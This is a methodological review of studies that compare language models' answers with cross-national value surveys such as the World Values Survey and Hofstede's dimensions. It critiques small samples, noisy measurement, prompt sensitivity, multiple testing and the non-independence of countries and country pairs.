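None of the ten results is significant, and the smallest p-value is 0.103. If there were no associations and the tests were independent, the smallest of ten p-values would average about 0.09, so even the best result is about what chance would produce. The researchers described GPT-2 Large and BLOOM as moderately to strongly aligned on Pew and suggested that size and multilingual training might help, but added that they could make no strong claims.

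Both of the higher Pew correlations depend on one topic, sex between unmarried adults, which has the largest variance in the survey and in the scores of GPT-2 Large and BLOOM. The eight data points can be reconstructed approximately from the published variances. Without that topic, the correlation falls to about 0.2 for GPT-2 Large and about −0.2 for BLOOM. Meijer and colleagues correlated variances rather than the standard deviations that Ramezani and Xu had used, and squaring the standard deviations gives such an outlier more influence.

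There is also no good evidence that these two models do better on Pew than on the World Values Survey. With so few topics, even the large gap between 0.617 and −0.115 has a p-value of about 0.10.

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), Mohammadi and colleagues published the same ten correlations and p-values, so treating the two papers as separate replications would count the same evidence twice.

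### Why GPT-2 Medium changed sign

GPT-2 Medium is the only model with both a significant result in the original study and a printed result in the follow-up. Its correlation on the World Values Survey was 0.734 in the original study and −0.195 in the follow-up. Both studies used the same 19 topics, so the small number of topics is a poor explanation for the gap. A gap this large would be significant even if chance errors had pushed the two correlations in exactly opposite directions.

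A likelier cause is the prompt, because Meijer and colleagues averaged the scores from both templates:

| Model and survey | "In [country]" | "People in [country] believe" | Both templates, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, World Values Survey | 0.734 | −0.357 | −0.195 |
| GPT-2 Large, World Values Survey | not significant | −0.356 | −0.115 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Pew | not significant | 0.184 | −0.090 |
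| GPT-2 Large, Pew | not significant | 0.542 | 0.617 |

The follow-up's results resemble those from the second template. In both, GPT-2 Large has a negative correlation on one survey and a positive one on the other. If the second template produced larger differences between countries, it would dominate the average. The follow-up also replaced missing answers with zero, which could raise a topic's variance in the survey, but this would matter much only if the missing answers were concentrated in a few topics.

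The follow-up failed to replicate the GPT-2 Medium result, which the original paper's appendix had already given reason to doubt. The correlation of 0.734 is unlikely to be a chance result among 12 tests, but it depends on one wording of the prompt and is not a stable property of the model. GPT-2 Large had no significant result on the World Values Survey in the original study either, and the results for OPT, Qwen and BLOOM are new tests. The intervals for these four models rule out correlations above about 0.43 with these prompts, but not weaker ones. The Pew results are too noisy to support a conclusion either way.

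The five negative correlations on the World Values Survey are not independent failures either. Scores from GPT-2 Large, Qwen and BLOOM varied more between countries on suicide than on any other topic, and suicide ranked second for GPT-2 Medium. If several models misjudge one topic in the same way, that topic can lower all their correlations.

### Other comparisons in the follow-ups

Both Utrecht papers also conclude that models understate disagreement between countries. The average variance was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models' scores. This comparison is weak because log-probabilities and survey scales have no natural common unit. Multiplying a model's scores by three would make its variances nine times as large without changing any correlation.

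In another test, Meijer and colleagues had the models judge whether people in two countries had similar or dissimilar views on a topic, then compared the judgments with groups of countries derived from the surveys. Two of ten chi-squared tests were significant: GPT-2 Medium on the World Values Survey (p = 0.004) and BLOOM on Pew (p = 0.032). Only the first remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The researchers took the GPT-2 Medium result as a sign that this model might understand moral differences better than the others.

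However, a chi-squared test can give a significant result even when a model is wrong more often than right, and GPT-2 Medium was right in only 48.5% of cases. The reported precision and recall imply that it chose "similar" slightly more often for countries from different groups than for countries from the same group. BLOOM's result is also in the wrong direction. The p-values are doubtful too, because the test treats repeated trials on the same few topics as independent.

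### Newer models

*EvalMORAAL*, in which Mohammadi and colleagues tested 20 newer models, gives some indirect evidence. Its main results include the average size of the error on each topic, but not a comparison of spreads. For the three models with the highest correlations (Claude-3-Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro), the average error was 0.324 for violence against other people and 0.262 for sex before marriage.

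Views on violence against other people vary little between countries in the survey data, with a variance of only 0.015, or a standard deviation of about 0.12. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that violence is difficult for the models partly because views on it vary strongly between cultures. Someone who gave every country the exact world average would have an average error of at most 0.12, far below the models' 0.324. The models' errors on this topic must come mostly from misjudging how strongly people everywhere condemn violence, or from predicting differences between countries that the surveys don't show.

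For sex before marriage, the standard deviation is about 0.47, and the models' average error is well below that, so their scores probably reflect some real differences in where people accept it. Correlating the models' scores on this topic alone with the survey's across the 55 countries would test that directly.

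## Ten questions or six dimensions: how much a few items can show

Thirteen countries or eight topics is a small sample for a correlation. Each country's or topic's score also depends on a few questions, only four for a Hofstede dimension, and on the researcher's prompt. The score may change when someone repeats the measurement. Even if it stays the same, it may be wrong for other questions on the same subject.

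### Twelve models on a ten-question map

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map places countries by their answers to ten survey questions about topics such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride. A statistical method condenses the answers into two coordinates, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Researchers have placed language models on the same map by asking them the same questions.

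Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how steady those positions are. They used 12 models, from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small open ones such as Mistral-7B, and 88 countries for reference. Each model answered the same survey questions under 30 versions of the instructions, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". The researchers then repeated one version with ten random seeds, which vary the model's choice among likely answers.

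For each model and question, this gives a standard deviation across seeds and another across wordings. The signal is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question, and the noise-to-signal ratio is

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

For example, the small model Gemma2-2B rated the importance of God on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.62 across seeds and 1.52 across wordings, while the standard deviation of the models' averages was 1.90. The ratio of the sum of the first two to the third is 3.14/1.90, or 1.65.

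Three of the 120 model-question pairs have no noise-to-spread ratio because a model refused to answer. Of the other 117, the noise exceeds the spread between models in 49 (42%). The median ratio is 0.87 and the highest is 5.56. The ratio exceeds 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, which is comparable to the distances between real countries. It moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11, but that model's position was implausibly secular, beyond the top edge of the plotted map.

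The count of 49 depends on how the two kinds of noise combine. Nguyen and Ahmad added the standard deviations, deliberately choosing an upper limit. This overstates the total noise if the sources are independent, because then their variances add. With the usual rule, the square root of σ_seed² + σ_prompt², about 37 pairs remain above 1. However, the seed test probably understated the noise of the three commercial models, especially Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose σ_seed is zero by construction.

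The signal is uncertain too, because it comes from at most 12 models. If models' averages are roughly normally distributed, the true spread could be 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate, so a ratio of 1 could really be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. The signal also depends on which models the researchers chose. Adding several that answer alike would shrink the spread and raise every ratio, even if no model became less steady. Despite its name, σ_culture measures disagreement between models, not between countries.

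The broadest result still held. Under the neutral tone, all ten models with complete answers were in the self-expression half of the map. The evidence supports that result but is too weak to show which country a particular model resembles.

### Answer formats and the spread between countries

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effect of a questionnaire's format with real differences between countries. They tested five of the strongest models of their time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In the first experiment, the models answered 180 four-option questions from the World Values Survey and Pew. The researchers reversed the order of the options or asked for the full text of the chosen answer instead of its number, neither of which changes the meaning of the question.

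On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries with complete data was 0.114, about a third of the distance between neighbouring options. The format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that. The published formula for the shift is

|w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|,

where μ is the average answer in each format and w is that format's share of the answers. With equal shares of one half, this is only half the difference between the averages. If the calculations followed the formula, the real shifts were twice as large as reported.

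Such a shift distorts a correlation only if it moves some countries' scores more than others'. The models answered these questions without a country in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a model's own position is unstable, but not how much a ranking of countries would change. Similarly, Nguyen and Ahmad's friendly and combative tones both tended to push models toward self-expression, and any part of that push shared by all models leaves their order unchanged.

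A second experiment examined choices instead of stated values. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, for example one individualist and one collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Khan and colleagues varied four features of the task:

- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately
- whether it gave its reasons before the rating
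- whether the scale had four, five or six options
- whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Four features and six dimensions give 24 tests. The researchers ran a separate permutation test for each, shuffling the ratings between the conditions 10,000 times. Fourteen of the p-values are below 0.05, while chance alone would produce 1.2 on average. The published results are not corrected for multiple tests, but a correction would remove few of the significant ones. Eleven p-values are below 0.001, so they pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/24, or 0.0021, and the Benjamini-Hochberg correction keeps at least 13.

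Showing that one dimension is more sensitive than another requires a test that compares them directly. Khan and colleagues describe long-term orientation and uncertainty avoidance as the most sensitive to the model's role, and power distance as more consistent, but they base this on separate tests. The first two have p-values below 0.001 and the third is not significant. The effect sizes are also hard to compare. Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.298 on uncertainty avoidance, which was not significant, while changing the number of options had a significant effect of 0.043. Differences in sample size could explain this, and so could the effect-size formula, which does not give zero when two conditions have equal averages but different shares of the ratings. If both averages are 0.5 and the shares are 80% and 20%, it gives 0.3. The permutation test is still valid, because shuffling the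 ratings leaves the shares unchanged.

In a third experiment, the models answered as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.1 times the distance between two countries, or 1.9 times with a prompt that software had optimised on example answers. Part of this gap arises because a country's average falls between the options, while a model picks one of them. Even a model that always chose the most common answer would be some distance from the average.

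The last experiment shows that a result can depend entirely on the scale. For every pair of 11 countries, GPT-4o rated how strongly it would prefer to save a life in one rather than the other. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the countries received different scores, in line with an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time and all 11 countries scored 0.50. A researcher could calculate a correlation between the first set of scores and any survey, but not for the second set, because its scores don't vary.

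### Whether some dimensions predict the rest

Researchers who find a match on individualism may conclude that a model resembles a culture in general. Khan and colleagues tested that inference too. They divided 65 countries at random among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's 24 questions as a person from each of its 13 countries. A clustering algorithm then grouped countries with similar scores on all six dimensions. The researchers repeated the grouping with each of the 62 smaller sets of dimensions, and did the same with human scores. They measured agreement between groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones.

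When countries were grouped by only one or two dimensions, agreement with the grouping by all six was close to chance, for people as well as models. Agreement rose above 0.8 as more dimensions were included. Much of this rise is to be expected, because the full grouping includes every dimension in the smaller set and, for a set of five, adds only one. The low agreement for small sets is more informative, since even this overlap did not raise it far above chance. A better test would avoid the overlap by grouping the countries by three dimensions and comparing the result with a grouping by the other three.

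Some of the clusters in the models' results may also reflect which model answered for a country rather than the country's culture. Each model answered for different countries, so a model that tended to choose extreme ratings could make its own 13 countries look alike.

Khan and colleagues also compared the sets that included a given dimension with those that left it out. In the human scores, indulgence increased agreement the most and masculinity reduced it the most. In the models' scores, uncertainty avoidance increased it the most and long-term orientation reduced it the most. The significance tests for these contributions count each set of dimensions as one observation, but the 62 sets overlap and all use the same 65 countries, so they carry far less information than 62 independent observations.

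In surveys of people, scores on one dimension only weakly predict scores on another. This is not a defect, since there would be little reason to have six dimensions if one could stand in for the others. But it means a correlation on individualism is evidence only about individualism.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

Suppose that each country's measured score is its true score plus random noise. The reliability of the measured scores is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by both standard deviations. Random noise does not change the covariance on average, because it is unrelated to anything else, but it increases the standard deviations. The true standard deviation is the measured one times the square root of the reliability, so

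observed r = true r × √(reliability of model scores × reliability of survey scores).

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.38, which is 0.6 times the square root of the product of the reliabilities (0.63). A single answer has a reliability of 0.5 when its noise is as large as the true spread, a noise-to-signal ratio of 1. In a study of 13 countries, the drop in correlation from 0.6 to 0.38 would reduce the power from about 59% to 24%.

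Dividing an observed correlation by 0.63 recovers the true one on average but does not restore the lost precision. With 13 countries, an observed correlation of 0.38 has a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.77. After the division, the estimate is 0.6 and the interval runs from −0.34 to 1.22, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the noise in the two scores is unrelated, which is not true when two models receive the same awkward translation.

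Noise does not make significant results conservative estimates, either. In the example, it lowers the average estimate to 0.38, but the significance threshold for 13 countries stays at 0.55, so every significant positive estimate is well above the average. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Loken and Gelman showing that measurement error, combined with selection by significance, can reverse a conclusion as well as weaken it.

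### Four questions and forty

Averaging more questions makes a score more reliable. If a questionnaire becomes k times as long, the true part of the total score grows k-fold and its variance grows by k². The noise in different questions partly cancels, so its variance grows only by k. This leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability).

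A realistic starting value for the reliability of Hofstede's dimensions is low. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* included Hofstede's four questions for each of individualism, power distance and indulgence. Cronbach's alpha, which can serve as an estimate of reliability, was below 0.30 for all three when calculated from country averages, and the paper left the scales out of its analysis.

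If a four-question dimension has a reliability of 0.30, a category of 40 similar questions, which is ten times as long, has a reliability of 10 × 0.30/(1 + 9 × 0.30) = 3/3.7, or 0.81. The table shows how reliability affects the observed correlation when the true correlation is 0.6.

| Questions | Reliability | Observed r if only the model's scores are noisy | Observed r if both are equally noisy |
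|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

A study could therefore find a correlation of 0.18 on a Hofstede dimension and 0.49 on a long World Values Survey category because the category has more questions, even if the model matched people's values equally well on both.

The formula assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for both surveys. The World Values Survey's longest category, on social values, norms and stereotypes, covers too many subjects for its questions to be interchangeable. Gerlach and Eriksson found a negative alpha for Hofstede's power distance questions, which means that countries scoring high on one question tended to score low on others. The formula gives no meaningful result for a negative alpha, and improving the scale would require different questions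 rather than more of the same kind.

High consistency can also mislead. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models many times and examined how the answers to different questions varied together. The patterns in the models' answers differed more from people's than any two countries' patterns did from each other. When Mistral best matched Americans' average answers, its answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated than people's were. A model that answers everything from one stereotype will have a high alpha because its answers agree with one another, but alpha doesn't show whether they agree for the same reason people's answers do.

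### More runs or more questions

Asking the same four questions ten times also produces 40 answers, but they provide less information than answers to 40 different questions. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that divides the variance of scores by source, explains why.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare countries. Part of the variance in a model's answers lies between countries on all questions alike, which is the signal. Another part is specific to a country and a question: the model might rate Germans as individualist in general but not on time for family life. The rest is random variation between runs. With q questions and r runs of each,

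reliability = V(country) / (V(country) + V(country × question)/q + V(run)/(q × r)).

The number of runs appears only in the last term, so adding runs cannot reduce the second. In an invented example where the three variances are 3, 18 and 10, four questions asked once have a reliability of 0.30.

| Questions | Runs of each | Answers per country | Reliability if the same questions are repeated | Reliability if new questions are drawn |
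|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.997 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

If four questions are each asked ten times, a second round of the same questions would reproduce the scores almost perfectly, but four new questions on the same subject would not. With only four questions, reliability can't exceed 0.40, however many runs are added. Asking 40 questions once requires the same number of answers as asking four questions ten times, but gives a reliability of 0.81.

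*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applied the theory to simulated data in which three models rated 120 texts, with four prompts and five runs. Agreement between runs of the same prompt and model was 0.93. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 after allowing for other equally acceptable prompts and models, and five runs raised it to 0.78. Four ratings from two prompts and two models reached 0.88. The theory also separates errors that shift all the ratings equally from errors that reorder the texts, and only errors that reorder the texts affect a correlation.

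Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a similar limit in 350,000 real ratings of AI systems by language-model judges. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, one judge needed 77 tasks to reach a reliability of 0.75, while two judges needed only 30. No number of tasks was enough for a single judge to reach 0.80. This limit came from having too few judges rather than too few questions, but the algebra is the same. It nearly vanished when judges compared two answers instead of rating one, so the limit depends on the study's design. Anand also found that a caching system had at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated ratings, which would have made the judges seem perfectly consistent if nobody had noticed.

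Repeated runs are still useful. Libovický found that the average distance between a model's answers and a population's settles only after about 100 samples, while most earlier studies used between one and ten. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most likely next word, removes the variation between runs, but it can give a different result from the average of many samples. Where a model's answer probabilities are available, they can replace most of the sampling. Jian, Mou and colleagues compared the two methods on World Values Survey questions in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) and found an average similarity of 0.98 between the probabilities and the results of 100 samples. Both methods give a precise score for the chosen questions.

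Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Lee distinguishes reliability for a fixed set of questions from reliability over the whole subject they represent, which can never be higher. Someone who wants to know whether a model reproduces countries' answers to four particular questions can treat those questions as fixed. Differences specific to a country and a question then count as part of the signal, because the people surveyed answered the same questions. A claim about individualism needs reliability over the whole subject, and so does a comparison with Hofstede's published scores, which come from an older questionnaire.

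### What a correction for multiple tests leaves alone

Bonferroni and the other corrections do not account for noise in the scores. If noise has reduced a true correlation of 0.6 to an observed 0.38, a correction only makes the correlation harder to detect.

A correction for multiple tests also doesn't show whether a result would hold for other questions. Suppose a model's scores on four questions correlate with a survey's at 0.7 across 60 countries. The p-value is far below one in a million, and the result would pass a Bonferroni correction for thousands of tests. The correlation could still disappear with four other questions, because the test treats the countries as a sample and the questions as fixed. It could also disappear with a different prompt, as GPT-2 Large's change of sign between two templates suggests.

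Khan and colleagues' cover-letter results are a useful case because they are not all due to chance. The 11 that remain significant after Bonferroni correction are good evidence that ratings change with the scale, the role or the request for reasons. A researcher who used only one version of the task would have missed these changes, however strict the correction.

### Dropping one dimension out of eleven

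Jian and colleagues provide evidence that the results of a broad questionnaire depend less on which questions are included. They had nine open models simulate the answers of people in 59 countries to 160 World Values Survey questions, in 11 dimensions of between 4 and 42 questions each. For each country, they measured how closely the simulated answers matched the real ones, averaged the results within dimensions and then averaged the dimensions. They repeated the calculation 11 times, leaving out a different dimension each time, and the ranking of countries barely changed. Its average rank correlation with the original was between 0.939 and 0.983, depending on the model.

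The wording of the prompt also mattered little in this study. Switching between five ways of describing the simulated person, from a list of attributes to a paragraph written by a model, changed average accuracy by less than 1.3%. Nguyen and Ahmad's results showed large shifts, but an average over 160 questions can hide changes that cancel out.

These rankings order countries by how accurately the models simulate their people, not by the people's values. A model could be equally accurate for two countries with opposite opinions, so a ranking by individualism or religiosity could be unstable even though this one is stable.

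The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because each shortened score contains ten of the full score's 11 dimensions. Even if the dimensions were unrelated, with equal variances, the average of ten would correlate with the average of all 11 at √(10/11), or about 0.95. Some of the published correlations are above that value and others are below it. They show that no single dimension determines the ranking, but they are weak evidence that accuracy on some dimensions predicts accuracy on others.

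When Jian and colleagues weighted every question equally instead of every dimension, the new ranking of countries correlated with the old one at 0.935, but the ranking of the nine models by how evenly their accuracy was spread across countries correlated with its original version at only 0.567. A more direct test of how well a few dimensions can represent the rest would be to split the 11 dimensions into two groups and correlate the countries' accuracy in one with their accuracy in the other. Because the groups would share no questions, unrelated dimensions would give a correlation near zero instead of 0.95.

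## Sixteen languages and forty-three countries: recent studies with few independent units

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) collected about 74,000 passages from 11 models, but could compare them with the World Values Survey across only 16 languages. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compared the distances between 43 countries instead of each country's own score. This gave 903 pairs of countries, but far fewer independent observations.

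### Placing a neutral text between two arguments

Amayuelas and colleagues asked each model to write about 14 topics, such as democracy, immigration and renewable energy, in each of the 16 languages. On every topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides:

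1. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A simple classifier, which the paper calls a probe, learns to tell the ten passages in favour from the ten against.
3. The classifier estimates the probability p that a neutral passage belongs with those in favour. The passage's score is 2p − 1, so a probability of 0.7 gives 0.4.
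4. The researchers repeat this with two other embedding models, put the three sets of scores on a common scale and average them. The average over the ten neutral passages is the neutral point.

Each combination of model, language and topic has its own classifier, which scores the model's neutral texts in a language against its two arguments in that language. This avoids imposing one definition of the two sides on every language, but it makes the scores relative, whereas survey respondents answer on a fixed scale. If a model's argument against immigration is harsh in one language and mild in another, the same neutral text could get different scores.

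Differences involving the language of the prompt made up 62% of the systematic variance in the scores, and differences involving the model made up 12%. Some of the language effect may come from translation, because every model received the same translated phrases. Replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language.

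### More passages, but still 16 languages

To check reliability, Amayuelas and colleagues repeatedly split each set of ten neutral passages into two halves. Averaged over the 11 models, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.870 across all languages and topics. The Spearman-Brown formula raises this to 0.930 for the full ten passages. The published variance components imply that this figure includes differences between topics, which don't affect a correlation across languages on one topic. Without those differences, reliability is still high, at about 0.90. This estimate doesn't account for translation errors, because both halves use the same translations.

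The researchers found suitable World Values Survey questions for 11 of the 14 topics. They averaged the answers for each country, then combined the countries into language scores, weighting each country by its number of native speakers. This reduced the survey's 66 countries to 16 units. For each topic, they calculated a Spearman correlation between the neutral points and the survey scores. None of the 11 correlations was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

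With 16 languages, a single correlation must reach about 0.50 to be significant. If only one topic has a low p-value, its correlation must reach about 0.66 to be significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The table gives the power for both cases, calculated with Fisher's method as for the 13 countries in the earliest study.

| True correlation | Power without correction | Power for one topic alone, after correction |
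|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 61% |

Ten times as many passages would raise the reliability from 0.90 to about 0.99. If the true correlation is 0.5, this would increase the power of a single test from 46% to 50%. Doubling the number of languages instead would increase the power to about 80%.

Adding models would not help much either. The average over models would become steadier, but it would still have only 16 values, one per language. Counting each of the 11 models separately would give 176 points, but each language's survey score would be repeated 11 times. The models' scores are also similar. The average of ten models correlated with the eleventh model's pattern across languages and topics at 0.61 on average, or about 0.9 after allowing for noise.

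*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on brain recordings, distinguishes generalising to new measurements from generalising to new subjects or conditions. Similarly, more passages give a better estimate of what repeating the study in the same 16 languages would find, but only more languages can show whether the result would hold in others.

The survey scores may also be a poor match for the texts. The healthcare score, for example, averages five questions, including ones about the respondent's own health and whether suicide and euthanasia are justifiable, while the models wrote for and against "medical services". Even if a model perfectly reflected the values of a language's speakers, the scores for its texts might not correlate with the survey scores.

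### How to word a null result

Amayuelas and colleagues describe their result as "no detectable alignment rather than a demonstrated absence of one" and explain that the test is underpowered with 16 languages. This is the right conclusion, and few researchers word it so carefully. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding. They estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as the absence of an effect, and only 4% to 8% discuss the possibility that the study missed a real effect.

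The higher figures depend on a strict standard. Murphy and colleagues counted statements about the sample alone, for example that two groups "were" alike. When an article contained several statements, they usually coded the one that best revealed the authors' understanding, which was often the incorrect one. They estimated that 54% to 62% of articles explicitly claimed no effect in the wider population.

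*Clash of Languages* puts its careful wording in an appendix. The main text says only that "neither test finds alignment beyond chance", which a reader could easily take as evidence that there is no alignment. The phrase "no detectable alignment" also leaves out what the study could have detected. A fuller version would be: "Across 16 languages, no correlation with the survey was significant after correction for 11 topics. If only one topic had a true correlation of 0.5, the study had about a 20% chance of detecting it." The correlations and their confidence intervals belong beside this statement. With 16 languages, an estimate of exactly zero has an interval from −0.50 to 0.50.

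Together, the 11 results are some evidence against correlations as large as 0.5 on every topic, but almost none against a strong correlation on one or two. If all 11 true correlations were 0.5 and the tests were independent, the chance of finding no significant correlation after correction would be at most about 9%. The tests share languages, so the real chance is probably higher.

In the other test mentioned in the main text's sentence, Amayuelas and colleagues checked whether languages with similar neutral points belong to the same civilisation, using groups such as Western, Orthodox and Islamic. They ran this comparison in 330 ways. The adjusted Rand index, on which 0 is chance agreement, ranged from −0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.03. The results varied with the choice of method, but all 330 versions used the same 16 languages. Here too, the researchers concluded only that they could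 not distinguish the agreement from chance.

### 903 distances from 43 countries

Arif and colleagues gave each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B) 9,261 everyday scenarios, such as receiving a present at a party, each set in a named country. Just before the model began its answer, they recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers had computed from the prompt. They averaged these lists for each country and subtracted the average over all 75 countries. Two countries are close if their resulting lists point in similar directions.

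The World Values Survey covered 43 of these countries. The researchers described each country by 35 numbers (average answers to 33 questions and two broader value scores) and used them to calculate the distances between countries. Since 43 countries form 43 × 42/2 = 903 pairs, they could correlate 903 distances in a model with 903 in the survey.

| Spearman correlation with survey distances | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
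|---|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen in advance | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Same layer, after removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Layer with the highest correlation | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

To remove the effect of geography, the researchers predicted both sets of distances from how far apart two countries are and whether they lie in different regions or subregions. They then correlated the parts of the two sets that these predictions left unexplained. Geographic distance alone correlated with the survey distances at 0.25, so location could have produced much of the original agreement. The researchers had chosen the layers in an exploratory run on separate scenarios. If they had reported the best layer instead, the correlations for Llama and Gemma would have been much higher, partly because the largest of many estimates tends to be too large.

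The 903 distances are not independent, because every country appears in 42 of them. This invented example has four countries and therefore six distances, given as ranks:

| Pair | Survey distance | Model distance | Model distance after exchanging A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A–C | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| A–D | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B–C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B–D | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| C–D | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The two original rankings have a correlation of 0.77. For six independent units, 37 of the 720 possible orders would match at least this well, a one-sided p-value of 0.05. But most of the agreement arises because country D is unlike the other three, which makes all three of its distances large in both the survey and the model.

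A Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to study clusters of cancer cases, accounts for this. It shuffles whole countries instead of single distances. When A and D swap places in the model, all their distances move with them, as in the last column, and the correlation falls to −0.43. Four countries can be arranged in only 24 ways, and five of these give a correlation of 0.77 or more. The p-value is therefore 5/24, or 0.21, four times the p-value for independent units.

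The effective sample size shows how much difference this can make for 43 countries. Each pair shares a country with 82 other pairs. Let ρx be the correlation between two model distances that share a country, and ρy the same for survey distances. If the model and the survey are unrelated, the variance of their estimated correlation grows, as it did for the topic-country pairs, by a factor of about

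1 + 82 × ρx × ρy.

If both values are 0.2, the 903 pairs are equivalent to about 211 independent pairs. Neither value can exceed 0.5 if the countries are independent, because each distance depends equally on two countries. When both values are 0.5, the 903 pairs are equivalent to only 42 independent pairs, one fewer than the number of countries.

Arif and colleagues gave no intervals for the comparison with the survey, but their comparison of the models with one another suggests how wide those intervals might be. Over the 2,775 pairs formed by 75 countries, the distances in Llama and Gemma correlate at 0.70, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.78, obtained by resampling countries. About 150 independent observations would give an interval that wide, and the intervals for the other two pairs of models correspond to 130 to 140. If precision grows in proportion to the number of countries, 43 countries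 would be equivalent to about 80 independent observations. The intervals for the correlations with the survey would then be roughly 0.13 to 0.52 for Llama, 0.07 to 0.47 for Gemma and 0.34 to 0.66 for Qwen.

Resampling pairs instead of countries would make such intervals too narrow. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), a study of 81 languages, notes that its resampling of pairs ignores the dependence between pairs that share a language. Its main analysis accounts for this dependence by estimating an effect for each language and adding half the effect of each of the two languages to the pair.

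### The smallest p-value that 2,000 shuffles allow

The 43 countries can be arranged in far too many ways to try them all, so Arif and colleagues used 2,000 random shuffles. Both before and after they removed geography, all three models had a p-value of 0.0005. This is the lowest value that 2,000 shuffles can give. If m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that match or exceed the observed result, the p-value is

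p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If none of the 2,000 shuffles reaches the observed correlation, the p-value is 1/2,001. The 1 is added because the observed arrangement is one of the possible arrangements.

Leaving the observed arrangement out of the count can give a p-value of zero, which can produce false positives when there are many tests. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have a p-value of zero, and these would remain significant after any correction, at any threshold.

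The lower limit on p-values also restricts how many tests can be corrected for. For six tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0083, which a p-value of 0.0005 easily meets. For more than 100 tests, no result could pass with 2,000 shuffles. Arif and colleagues examined 75 layers across the three models. Testing each layer before and after removing geography would have required 150 tests and about 3,000 shuffles.

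Gemma's correlation of 0.23 and Qwen's of 0.52 have the same p-value because both exceeded every shuffled correlation. Qwen's probably did so by much more, so the identical p-values do not mean the evidence is equally strong. Running a million shuffles could reveal the difference, but it would not make the estimates more precise or increase the number of countries.

### Galton's problem

A Mantel test accounts for each country appearing in many pairs, but it assumes that the countries are interchangeable. In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs in different societies. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have inherited a custom from a common ancestor or copied it from one another, in which case they were not separate cases. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the same difficulty for languages, which resemble one another because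 of shared ancestry and contact.

In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) found that location and shared cultural ancestry often explained more than half of the variation in national values between countries. They measured shared ancestry by how closely the countries' languages are related. They then simulated pairs of unrelated variables for 236 countries. When location strongly influenced both variables, ordinary regressions found a false association up to 77% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. When shared ancestry strongly influenced both, the rate was up to 36%.

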